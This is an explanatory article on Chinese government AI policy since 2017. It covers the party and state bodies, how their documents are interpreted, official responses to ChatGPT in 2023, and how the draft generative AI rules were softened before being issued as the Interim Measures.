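# Chinese government policy on AI since 2023 and its response to advances in frontier models

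## Who makes AI policy in China and how its documents are read

Chinese policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the plans, rules, standards and spending programmes that the Chinese Communist Party and the government use to promote and control the technology. It became national policy in 2017, when the government published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. For the next five years officials dealt mostly with particular applications, such as facial recognition and the algorithms that choose what people see on their phones. After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, officials turned their attention to frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

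Chinese AI policy changed repeatedly from 2023 on, and several of the changes came within months of a model release that altered what people believed AI could do or who led in it. It is harder to establish whether the releases caused the changes, because the leaders who make these decisions meet in private. Outsiders rely mostly on published documents, and to interpret one they need to know which body issued it and what powers that body has.

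### The institutions

The party stands above the state and is led by the Politburo, a body of 24 senior officials chaired by Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary. The Politburo generally meets once a month to discuss proposals and check progress on earlier goals, according to Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). Central commissions, party bodies that each oversee one field, do much of the work of turning its decisions into policy. Xi usually chairs these commissions but does not manage every detail, as Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* explains.

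The State Council, roughly equivalent to a cabinet, runs the government under Premier Li Qiang. It issued the 2017 plan and, in 2025, the plan for AI Plus, a programme for spreading AI through industry, services and administration. Bodies one level below it issue almost all of the regulations. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes those bodies as they stood in 2026.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and most public AI services, and has led the drafting of the binding rules. It is also the office of a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, so its officials have fairly direct access to the top leadership. Before 2023, the role of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, in AI was mainly to build computing infrastructure. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT, the leadership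 apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries.

The Ministry of Science and Technology probably wrote most of the 2017 plan. The ministry has since moved away from regulation and towards advising the leadership on the long-term course of science. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses of AI and supplies much of the technical expertise behind the CAC's rules. The Ministry of Commerce deals with export controls, and the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing AI for cyber vulnerabilities. Sheehan warns that parts of this account are informed speculation, because outsiders can see very little of how these bodies compete for authority.

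Xi set the direction for the AI rules, and nobody would propose anything that contradicted him. He has intervened personally elsewhere, for instance to cancel the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, but Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found no sign of this in the AI rules written up to the middle of 2023. State media had not described Xi as directing them, and many provisions came from academics and think tanks.

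Sheehan describes the process as a funnel with four layers. A change in the world, such as a new technical capability, creates a problem. Xi's priorities and party ideology define what kind of problem it is. Scholars, companies and journalists argue over remedies, and the bureaucracy drafts the text. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. In this account, a new model can prompt a policy without determining its content.

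### Kinds of document and their weight

No official list ranks Chinese policy documents, but their political authority runs roughly in this order:

| Document | Issuer | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party congress reports and Central Committee decisions | Party leadership | Set the direction for years, often with a sentence or less on AI | Decision of July 2024 calling for an AI safety supervision system |
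| Readouts (official summaries of closed meetings) | Usually Xinhua, the state news agency | Make the leaders' current line known | Politburo session on AI, April 2025 |
| Five-year plans | The party proposes, the government drafts, the legislature approves | Orient all economic policy | 15th plan, 2026–2030 |
| State Council plans and opinions | State Council | Give goals and tasks to ministries and provinces | 2017 AI plan; AI Plus opinions, 2025 |
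| Ministry rules | CAC and co-signing ministries | Bind companies | Deepfake rules, 2022 |
| Technical standards | Expert committees such as TC260, under the CAC | Turn rules into detailed requirements | Security requirements for generative AI |
| Signed articles in party media | Officials and scholars | Explain a line or argue for one | Commentaries in *People's Daily* |

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington calls the party congress report arguably the most authoritative document in the system. Articles, in the bottom row, vary most in authority because their weight depends on who wrote them. A professor's essay may present only one side of a debate, while a speech by Xi in the party journal *Qiushi* outranks any ministry document.

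The documents rank differently by practical effect than by formal authority. A company can clearly violate a CAC rule, which is hard to do with a sentence in a party decision. Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* ranks the State Council's AI Plus policy as less important than the 2023 rules for generative AI, even though those rules came from ministries.

Policy ideas also do not always start at the top. In December 2020 the Central Committee published a programme of legal reform, the first party document to call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC issued rules on the algorithms a year later and on deepfakes the year after that. Sheehan's earlier study finds that the CAC had itself lobbied for this instruction, helping to put its favoured issues before the Central Committee.

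Signatures are a further clue. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, the order of signatories on a major regulation is one measure of bureaucratic influence, with consequences for budgets and careers. The CAC signed the generative AI rules of July 2023 first and the NDRC second, ahead of five other bodies. On a later policy for AI in factories, which appears in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, the industry ministry came first and the CAC second. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.)

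### From a phrase to local plans and money

The 2017 plan shows how ministries and local governments turn a broad goal from Beijing into policy. The State Council announced its goal for 2030 without a detailed roadmap. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied the Chinese economy, describes the goal as a signal to mayors, university presidents and provincial transport chiefs that promoting AI would bring rewards. They responded by buying AI products, subsidising companies and adapting local policy. The industry ministry had a three-year action plan ready by December 2017, five months after the State Council's plan, according to MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). By mid-April 2018, 18 provinces and municipalities had drawn up their own AI plans, according to Stiftung Mercator's *MERICS Economic Indicators*.

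Local governments also control much of the money. Their share of public spending on science and technology rose from 48 per cent in 2007–2011 to 59 per cent in 2015–2016, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Officials had also been creating an average of 238 state venture capital funds a year, the Carnegie Endowment reports, and after 2017 they directed this existing system towards AI.

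There is still reason to doubt local numbers. Sichuan province set a target for its core AI industry twice as large as Beijing's, though Nesta notes that Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI firms. Local officials exaggerate to show that they are complying. A provincial plan therefore reliably shows that officials know what the central government wants, but not how much they will spend.

The delay between a statement by top leaders and the official response varies widely. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* describes how, after the Politburo first endorsed "general AI" in April 2023, Beijing's city government published two plans within weeks, and the state-run *Economic Daily* defined the term for readers. After Xi spoke about blockchain, the industry ministry and the CAC took 20 months to issue guidance citing his remarks.

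### Study sessions

Xi made those remarks at a study session, a Politburo meeting at which an expert lectures on one subject and Xi gives concluding instructions. *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (Hart 2021) counts 151 sessions between 2002 and mid-2021, about eight a year. Politburo members can suggest topics from their own fields, as can the party's central office and commissions, but Xi probably makes the final choice.

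Party staff then pick a lecturer and work with them on the text. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, one professor who spoke in 2013 said this took more than three months, and there can be up to three dress rehearsals. The session itself lasts about two hours. The expert lectures and makes recommendations, the members discuss them, and Xi speaks last. Xinhua's readout consists almost entirely of Xi's remarks and leaves out the lecture's content. Sometimes a fuller text follows. *Qiushi* printed the "main part" of *Xi Jinping's Speech to the Politburo Study Session on the Digital Economy* (Xi, 2022) three months after he gave it.

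Because these sessions take a long time to prepare, one held three weeks after a famous model release probably had some other origin, although Xi's staff could still adjust his remarks. A session four months after the release could well be a response to it. Ordinary monthly meetings can take up a new subject much faster.

Because the sessions are so heavily rehearsed, new policy is unlikely to begin there. According to ChinaTalk, they mostly settle and publicize the leader's view of a policy already under way, with occasional exceptions. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in *Translation* (2018) by DigiChina, a translation and analysis project at Stanford University, lists other uses, including building consensus among top leaders and improving their image. Ministries still pay attention to the sessions. After one on intellectual property in November 2020, the head of the national intellectual property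 office led officials in studying what Xi had said.

Drafters reuse stock phrases for years, so analysts compare readouts to find what has changed. The demand that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable" appears in the 2017 plan and in the readouts of both AI sessions, in 2018 and 2025, so it was not new in 2025. But Xi also called the risks "unprecedented" in 2025. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, of the research group Concordia AI, pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* on that year's session that the leadership had never used that word for AI risks before.

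This method depends on accurate translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and English reports from state media often leave out detail. In the same forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" was borrowed directly from international statements on AI safety. But the Chinese text uses the word for "international", as ChinaTalk observed and as CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates it. "Global" was Xinhua's English rendering. Xi was also talking about sharing the benefits of AI, whereas the safety researchers had meant protection from its dangers. Xi may still have borrowed the idea, but his wording is weaker evidence of this than Singer thought.

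### What outsiders cannot learn from the texts

Even a perfect translation shows only what the leadership chose to publish. Study sessions may reveal what worries the Politburo, or only what its members want the public to think worries them. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books* raised this caveat when Hu Jintao was still in power. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers compared the 2017 plan to a child's Christmas list and argued that its drafters included some passages purely to placate parts of the bureaucracy. He still thought such plans should be taken seriously, because officials use political capital to write them and spend money to carry them out.

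Omissions are the hardest thing to interpret. Helen Toner, of CSET, noticed that the 2025 readout doesn't mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The CAC had by then been regulating language models for almost two years, so the omission doesn't show that the leadership had overlooked them. It shows even less about what the leaders expect of AGI. Some decisions are not published at all. Nobody announced the NDRC's coordinating role, which outsiders know about from conversations and from the order of signatures.

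### The position at the end of 2022

When ChatGPT appeared, China's official AI goals still came from the State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives in English. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan, 400 billion, and 1 trillion by those same dates. The State Council acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms.

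Xi addressed the same weakness on 31 October 2018, at the Politburo's first study session on AI, where the computer scientist Gao Wen lectured. Xi told the Politburo that China must have the core technologies firmly in its own hands, and called for research on the legal and ethical problems of AI.

Regulation came later and grew out of a narrower concern. In 2017 party officials had turned against ByteDance's news apps, in which algorithms rather than editors decided what readers saw. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, finished in December 2021, ordered platforms to promote mainstream values and let users switch recommendations off. They also protected delivery workers from punishing schedules and set up a registry in which companies must file their algorithms. The deepfake rules, issued on 25 November 2022, required labels on synthetic content that might mislead and real-name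 registration for users. As written, they already covered machine-generated text when ChatGPT came out five days later.

Officials were confident when they wrote both sets of rules. Chinese firms led the world in facial recognition, and many in the party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In the same years, the government cracked down on the largest technology companies, including by fining Alibaba $2.8 billion.

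In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train large models. At the time, the controls looked like a serious and perhaps existential threat to Chinese AI, and officials made the decisions of early 2023 with that fear in mind. The early effect turned out to be modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chipmaker Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits.

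Until then, central documents had rarely mentioned general AI (通用人工智能). Heide notes that translators render the term differently depending on context. It can mean AGI, or it can mean general-purpose AI, which handles many kinds of task, as ChatGPT does, without necessarily matching people at them. The literal translation, "general AI", fits both meanings, and analysts disagree about which one Chinese officials intend.

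## ChatGPT and the Politburo's first call to develop general AI, 2023

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT to users in China, and Chinese companies hurried to build their own versions. On 7 February 2023, the day Google announced its chatbot Bard, the search company Baidu said it would finish internal testing of a similar product, Ernie Bot, in March. Alibaba and the online retailer JD.com said they were developing or planning others. A week later, the Zhengzhou Evening News (2023) wrote that ChatGPT had started a new technology race. It cited the scientist Huang Tiejun, who expected ChatGPT to become something like a new operating system. He also expected competition over large models to be the industry's main concern for ten years. The newspaper warned that ChatGPT sometimes states nonsense confidently and could be useful in information warfare.

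### Ministers and state media respond

By 14 February, Beijing's city government had promised to support leading companies in building models like ChatGPT, according to China Daily's *Beijing to support companies to develop ChatGPT-like models* (2023). The Politburo first addressed the subject ten weeks later.

Xinhua's economic information service published a briefing for investors and businesses on 23 February. In it, *从ChatGPT看人工智能产业发展* (Diao and Zhang, 2023) described ChatGPT as a product of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and suggested that it might mark a new stage for AI that works with text. It listed modest uses, such as writing code, extending novels and practising foreign languages, and noted that the United States still had the most AI companies.

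The Ministry of Science and Technology took questions on ChatGPT the next day. Its minister, Wang Zhigang, acknowledged that the system had made progress in understanding language and asked how China should deal with it ethically. Chen Jiachang, who headed the ministry's high-tech department, promised continued strong support for AI as a "strategic emerging industry", according to Global Times' *China to ramp up support for AI as a new strategic industry* (2023). Most of this was existing policy, with ChatGPT as the new example. Dawn's *China sees potential in ChatGPT-like technology* (2023) reports that Wang also said ethical limits on such technologies should not be so tight that they hold back development. Global Times, a party-owned tabloid, left this out and reported only his call for stronger ethical norms.

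Wang gave a fuller answer on 5 March, at the opening of the legislature's annual session, and the Chinese text is in Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023). He said ChatGPT had attracted attention because, as a large model, it effectively combined big data, large amounts of computing power and strong algorithms. He compared the task to building engines, which anyone can do but with varying quality, and to football, where every player dribbles and shoots but it is hard to do it as well as Messi. He said China had worked on AI for many years and had some results, but whether it could match OpenAI's results remained to be seen (拭目以待), a phrase that SCMP's *China's 'two sessions' 2023* (2023) translated as "wait and see".

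Wang's answer showed that, three months after ChatGPT's release, the minister responsible for science could name the ingredients of a large model. He also admitted in public that China might not be able to reproduce the result. Party officials had been far more confident the year before.

The Politburo had meanwhile held a study session on 21 February, but its subject was basic research. These sessions take a long time to prepare, so party staff had probably chosen the topic before ChatGPT became famous.

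### The Politburo readout of 28 April

The Politburo took up general AI almost five months after ChatGPT's release, at its regular quarterly meeting on the economy. The Chinese readout devotes one sentence to it: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险 (China should attach importance to developing general AI, create an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks). Jiang and Feng reported in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* that this was the first Politburo statement to include the term "general AI".

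The official English version, in Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), differs from the Chinese in two ways. It uses the term "artificial general intelligence", where the Chinese is ambiguous. It also speaks of "remaining on high alert against risks", where the Chinese uses the same mild verb, 重视 (to attach importance to), for preventing risks as for developing the technology. The English therefore makes the leadership seem both more interested in AGI and more alarmed by it than the original wording supports.

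The sentence ends the fifth of ten paragraphs, in a passage on modernizing industry. Just before it, the Politburo called for more charging points for electric vehicles, more energy storage and better power grids. The other paragraphs are about the economy after the pandemic. Growth had beaten expectations, but the Politburo considered this mostly a rebound and said demand was still insufficient. It wanted household incomes to rise, private and foreign investment to grow, and companies to settle their overdue bills. It also discussed small banks, the delivery of homes that buyers had already paid for, hidden local government debt, jobs for graduates, summer electricity supplies and grain.

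The headline of Caixin's report on the Politburo meeting, *China Politburo Says Economy 'Off to a Good Start'* (2023), also named boosting demand as the target. Trivium China's *New technologies, same old playbook* (2023) listed the sluggish recovery and technological self-reliance as the top issues.

So general AI came up as a possible new source of growth, in a meeting that was not about AI. The sentence still mattered, because the Politburo singled out only one other technology, electric vehicles and their supporting equipment. China already led in making electric vehicles, whereas the science minister had just admitted that it was behind in general AI.

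The new phrase was probably connected to ChatGPT, though support for AI itself was older. In December 2022 the party's annual economic conference had already called for faster research and wider use of AI and other frontier technologies, according to *人工智能产业布局提速* on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of Global Times. By April the party had added the word "general". Xinhua's economic information service, a state think tank, concluded in an annual report covering 2022 and 2023 that the arrival of ChatGPT had sped up China's work on AI and its effort to catch up with the United States.

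The Politburo did not say which risks it meant. The CAC had published draft rules for generative AI earlier in April, and Jiang and Feng took the rules and the Politburo's statement as a sign that leaders wanted the technology but feared its consequences. If they were right, the Politburo was mainly worried that chatbots would produce politically unacceptable text.

### The security meeting of 30 May

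A month later, on 30 May, AI came up at the National Security Commission's first meeting since the party congress of October 2022. The commission is a party organ chaired by Xi, and his deputies are Premier Li Qiang, the legislature's head Zhao Leji and Xi's chief of staff Cai Qi. According to Xinhua's English-language report, *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), the members spoke of worst-case scenarios and of preparing for "high winds, choppy waters, and even dangerous storms".

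These warnings were about national security in general, and AI appears only in a list of tasks near the end. In the Chinese text, Xinhua's *习近平主持召开二十届中央国家安全委员会第一次会议* (2023), the list starts with protecting political security, followed by improving security governance for networks, data and AI, then a national security risk monitoring system, legal work and public education. The commission approved documents on risk monitoring and on education, but Xinhua named none on AI.

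Foreign coverage made the meeting sound more concerned with AI than this. Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) put AI in the headline and noted that the meeting followed a warning from scientists and executives. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a statement that day calling the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. That statement can hardly have influenced the meeting, because the commission met in the afternoon in Beijing, between midnight and six in the morning in Washington, and party staff would have drafted its documents well before. Officials would have had time to notice an open letter from earlier that year, signed by more than 1,000 researchers and technologists, asking for a six-month pause in AI development, but nothing in the readout points to it.

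The Associated Press also quoted the *Beijing Youth Daily* as saying that the meeting had reinforced the need to assess potential risks and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Xinhua's Chinese text has no such sentence. The newspaper probably added a formula in use since 2017.

Heide translated the commission's phrase as a call for better "AI safety governance". The Chinese word, *anquan*, can mean either "safety" or "security", but "security" fits better in a list that begins with political security and groups AI with networks and data. The meeting shows that within six months of ChatGPT's release, China's top security body counted AI among the fields it had to govern, but it is poor evidence that its members were worried about AI escaping human control.

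### How official newspapers explained the phrase

After the Politburo introduces a term, party and government newspapers usually explain to officials how to interpret it. The *Economic Daily* quoted the April sentence and defined general AI as, in Heide's translation, "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition could apply to ChatGPT or to something far more advanced, because it does not specify how much of each quality a system needs. It also lacks a comparison between machines and people, which is central to most definitions of AGI.

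The *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, was clearer in an article published a couple of months after the Politburo meeting. The article referred directly to the meeting and distinguished "specialized AI" from "general-purpose AI" (通用人工智能). ChinaTalk explains that specialized systems are built for a single task while general-purpose systems can do several, and reports that the article considered general-purpose AI still in its "early stages". On this reading, the Politburo had endorsed technology like ChatGPT and had not addressed machines more intelligent than people.

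ChinaTalk also presents the opposing case, in a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer argues that AGI was a constant topic in the spring of 2023, so members of the Politburo must have discussed human-level AI when they approved a term that can mean that. This is plausible, but it is a guess about a private conversation, whereas officials across the country could read the explanation in the *People's Daily* and act on it.

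Other commentary that summer was also practical. Jiang's *Chinese state media drums up support for country's AI development initiatives* reports that an earlier June article in the *People's Daily* presented generative AI as a future part of work and daily life that would stimulate growth. Another commentary, on 26 June, called general AI an important force in a new industrial transformation and gave office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting as examples. The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) reports that the *People's Daily* also regretted China's lack of a type of chip that computes inside its own memory. The Chinese newspaper named online fraud and threats to intellectual property and personal privacy as risks.

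State media used the word "general" loosely. In June, China Daily's *China accelerating development of large language models* (2023) described a model that marks out objects in pictures as "generalist". The model came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute.

The academy addressed the ambiguity in October in *通用人工智能发展和治理需同步*, published by Huanqiu. It explained that the media and the public use the term for general-purpose AI, while specialists use it for AGI. It wrote that China should encourage general-purpose AI and strictly guard against AGI. No leader had distinguished the two so sharply, and an institute's opinion does not establish what the Politburo meant in April, but it does show that people close to the policy knew the term had two meanings and thought the difference important enough to explain.

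### Beijing city's measures

Local governments were more interested in what they could build than in definitions. After the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government issued two plans, one to promote general AI and one for an industry partnership. Heide found that they dealt mainly with two shortages.

Computing power was the more pressing of the two, and the city called the need for it "urgent" (紧迫). It planned a "compute partnership" between Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center, which would pool and subsidize capacity and apparently give the city's own model developers priority. It also intended to use computing centres in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, which suggests that developers in Beijing were already running short. Heide saw this as an effect of the American chip controls. The documents do show a shortage, but demand for chips was also rising because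 many companies were trying to build their own ChatGPT at the same time, and we can't tell from the shortage alone how much each cause contributed.

The other shortage was good training data. The city announced a data partnership with nine initial members and a trading platform meant to make high-quality data easier to obtain. It also planned a crowdsourced data-labelling service and considered opening more of its own records to developers.

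The city wanted research on more efficient algorithms, basic research on how AI systems reason and act as agents that carry out tasks with some independence, and exploration of routes to general AI other than large language models. This was more ambitious than anything in the national newspapers, but local plans emphasized ordinary applications. ChinaTalk's account of the Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong initiatives mentions healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

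The safety section would require models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning the ability to sway public opinion on a large scale, to pass a security assessment by regulators. The city also wanted independent non-profit organizations to develop tests for models, and it encouraged work on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), or getting an AI system to do what people intend. Heide found the interest in intent alignment striking because it was central to safety research at some leading Western companies.

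Much of ChatGPT's appeal came from how well it followed instructions, so officials who wanted the city's companies to match it also had a commercial reason to fund this research, even if they never thought about dangerous AI. The phrase therefore shows that the drafters knew the field's technical vocabulary, and perhaps that researchers had helped write the text. It is weaker evidence that city officials shared the worries that had led Western safety researchers to the problem.

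Heide describes the city of Beijing as leading the implementation of a national shift, and its measures did formally come after the readout. But the city had already announced its support for ChatGPT-like models in February, and a few weeks would have been little time to design the programme and enlist nine data partners. More likely, officials had begun earlier and the Politburo's sentence gave them authority to go ahead, or to go further.

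Other cities acted at about the same time. On 31 May Shenzhen issued an AI action plan for 2023 and 2024 and said it would set up a group of AI funds worth 100 billion yuan. Shanghai's planning agency let private firms use innovation vouchers to rent computing power and storage, and proposed that government departments rent privately built capacity. Experts cited in Huanqiu's round-up of these plans were already warning local governments against rushing in together and duplicating each other's projects.

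### The industry ministry's 1,024-GPU projects

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included general AI in a new funding round, which gives a rough idea of how large an effort the central bureaucracy had in mind. According to ChinaTalk, the projects aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train large models, by 2025. The round also covered humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse.

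By the target date, American companies were building clusters of about 100,000 chips, roughly a hundred times the ministry's goal of 1,024. The gap was smaller in 2023, when no one had yet built on that scale. But the ministry was setting a goal for two years ahead, and an official who expected training runs to keep growing quickly would probably have chosen a higher number.

This comparison is limited because the figure covers projects in one ministry's programme, while most of the money for large models in China came from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. The figure doesn't measure how much computing power the country had or show what the Politburo would have paid for. Export controls may also have made larger numbers look unrealistic. ChinaTalk's sceptic replies that chips were available but scattered, since China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024 across many small and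 often underused clusters. On either explanation, the ministry treated general AI as one promising technology among several and did not concentrate resources on it.

### What officials understood by mid-2023

Xu Xiaolan, a vice-minister of industry, opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 6 July 2023. She said her ministry would build a complete domestic supply chain, from chips through software frameworks to large models. She put the core AI industry at 500 billion yuan and more than 4,300 companies (Wang, 2023, *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放*). By that count, China had passed the State Council's 2025 target of 400 billion yuan two years early. The target, set in 2017, measured the size of the industry, so China could meet it early even while its science minister doubted that the country could match the leading model.

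Party newspapers openly acknowledged China's weaknesses in AI. On 14 July the *People's Daily* reprinted part of an *Economic Daily* article that began with the Politburo's sentence on general AI. People's Daily's *推动新一代人工智能创新发展* (2023) lists shortcomings in original algorithms, open-source systems, high-end chips, key components, sensors and skilled people. It proposes addressing them through the "new whole-nation system", in which the state organizes companies and institutes to work on a shared technical goal. Much of the list could have come from the 2017 plan, but ChatGPT made the shortcomings more urgent, and large models gave officials a concrete reason to want the chips.

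One senior official did speak of more radical possibilities. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science who later led China's delegation to the AI safety summit in Britain, told a conference in Beijing on 9 June that ChatGPT had hastened an era of general AI development and was leading a new industrial revolution. He said it would disrupt intellectual work such as writing, and change search engines and advertising. He also expected AI to produce "superintelligence". Safety researchers use that word for AI far beyond human ability, but Wu seems to have meant a partnership between people and computers, and he gave no date for it. The full passage, which CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* gives in Chinese and English, is about combining the perception and learning of living beings with the memory and calculation of machines.

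Neither the Politburo nor the National Security Commission published a forecast of when AI might match people, and the reported remarks of Wang, Xu and Wu contain none. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence came closest in its October article. It observed that large models had gained unexpected abilities as they grew, and predicted 10 to 20 years of economic benefits. It also warned that a system more capable than people might be impossible to control. The academy wrote that it was hard to predict when general-purpose AI might become AGI, and that China should begin preparing at once.

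## The 2023 rules for generative AI and how they were softened

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, 17 days before the Politburo first called for developing general AI, and took public comments until 10 May. In July the CAC, the NDRC and five other bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August. The final version eased the terms for companies on most points, but it kept the political limits on content and added a few duties.

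### What changed between April and July

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated the draft. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), part of an online archive of AI laws, has the final text in English. The main differences are these:

| Provision | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
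|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve data on the same four points |
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (ambiguous in Chinese) | Services to the public only, with an explicit exemption for research and internal use |
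| Correcting a model | Within three months, by retraining or similar methods | "Promptly", with a report to the authorities |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension or termination of service, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, no fines |
| Encouragement of development | One short article | Several articles on applications, chips, computing power and public data |

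The accuracy requirement was the hardest for developers. A language model writes by predicting likely words and sometimes produces fluent but false statements, so no company could promise that everything its chatbot wrote would be true, and no one could verify all the text needed to train a model. The Carnegie Endowment calls the April standard effectively impossible to meet. Under the July text, a company must make an effort to improve accuracy, which it can do and a regulator can check.

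The scope of the rules may have changed less than it appears to in English translation. Huang and colleagues translated the draft as covering the research, development and use of generative AI products as well as services to the public. But the Chinese sentence has no "and" between the two parts, so it can also mean that the rules apply to anyone who develops or uses such products to serve the public. If the CAC meant that, it never intended to regulate research inside companies, and the July text only made this explicit. Developers still gained some certainty, since they often test a model internally for months before releasing it.

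The CAC dropped the three-month deadline for correcting models, but a company that finds illegal content must now report it to the authorities, which the draft did not require. The draft required companies to suspend or cut off users who broke the law. Under the final rules, companies can start with a warning or limit what the user can do, but they have to keep records and report the user.

Dropping the fine did little to reduce the risk companies face if they break the rules. The fine was capped at about $14,000, which was little threat to a company like Baidu. Regulators can still suspend a service or punish companies under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

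The articles on development were mostly new. The CAC's draft had one sentence supporting innovation and international cooperation. The final rules provide for "tolerant and cautious" regulation that varies with the type of service. They also call for shared computing resources, public platforms for training data, and Chinese work on algorithms, chips and software. None of this gives a company an enforceable right, but it made clear to other ministries and local governments that they were supposed to help the industry as well as police it.

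Some smaller changes also helped companies. The April draft required a security assessment for every service offered to the public, whereas the final rules require one only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The duty to prevent addiction now covers only minors. The CAC also removed an article on checking users' real identities, though this probably changed little, because its deepfake rules already required real-name registration.

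The CAC kept the political requirements that generated content uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and not incite subversion or separatism. It deleted a vague ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, but added a ban on content that harms the nation's image. It also gained the power to ask other agencies to take technical measures, such as blocking access, against foreign services that break the rules.

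### Who asked for the changes

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the draft met unprecedented opposition from China's AI policy community. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, and the final text reflected many of their suggestions. Zhang Linghan, one of the leading scholars, published an explanation of the new rules in July under a title that included the phrase "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Zhang was using the party's own language to argue for looser rules, by treating technological backwardness as a danger to the state.

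Lawyers and companies also commented in public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) published a list of practical difficulties with the draft and suggestions for addressing them. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng used public statements by industry figures and legal experts to infer what they had probably told the CAC. This evidence is indirect and cannot show which comments led to which changes.

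The evidence that Baidu lobbied for changes is weaker. The Carnegie Endowment reports that large technology companies, Baidu in particular, quietly lobbied for changes like those the scholars wanted. But its only citation is a *Wall Street Journal* article of 16 March, almost four weeks before the draft came out, so the article cannot document lobbying against the draft. Baidu certainly had a motive, because it had released Ernie Bot in March to invited users only and needed rules it could comply with before it could open the chatbot to everyone.

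The NDRC's role is also uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment sees its place as second signatory as a sign that the economic planners were challenging the CAC's dominance. But the order may just be protocol, since the NDRC usually comes near the top when the government lists its departments. It is more telling that the NDRC signed at all. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), it signed neither the CAC's earlier algorithm rules nor its deepfake rules. The industry ministry and the police co-signed both, and the market regulator co-signed the algorithm rules.

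An agency that joins as a signatory can change the content of a rule. When the market regulator joined the algorithm rules in 2021, the final version gained a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, most likely at the regulator's request. The NDRC may similarly have asked for the article on computing resources and public data, because computing infrastructure had been its main work on AI. This is a guess, as neither body has published an account of their negotiations.

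### Catching up or ordinary consultation

The Carnegie Endowment attributes the softening mainly to Chinese companies' lag behind ChatGPT, American chip controls and a weak economy. Growth had fallen to about 3 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, while officials were revising the rules. In Carnegie's view, the leadership was willing to give up some control to help its companies catch up.

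The timing does not fully fit the explanation that China softened the rules because it was falling behind. The science minister had already admitted in March that China might not match ChatGPT, yet the CAC still wrote a strict draft in April. If falling behind did cause the softening, it probably did so by giving other ministries, scholars and companies a stronger argument against the CAC's restrictions.

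The softening could also be a normal result of how China drafts regulations. According to the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 study, a bureau of the CAC usually circulates its draft to the other bureaus and then to other ministries, publishes it for comment, revises it and circulates it again. More than a hundred experts may advise on a single rule. Regulators often rush out a first version and correct it later, so an unworkable clause in a draft is not surprising. Even if China had been ahead of the United States in AI, competent reviewers would have objected to requiring providers to guarantee that their training data was true.

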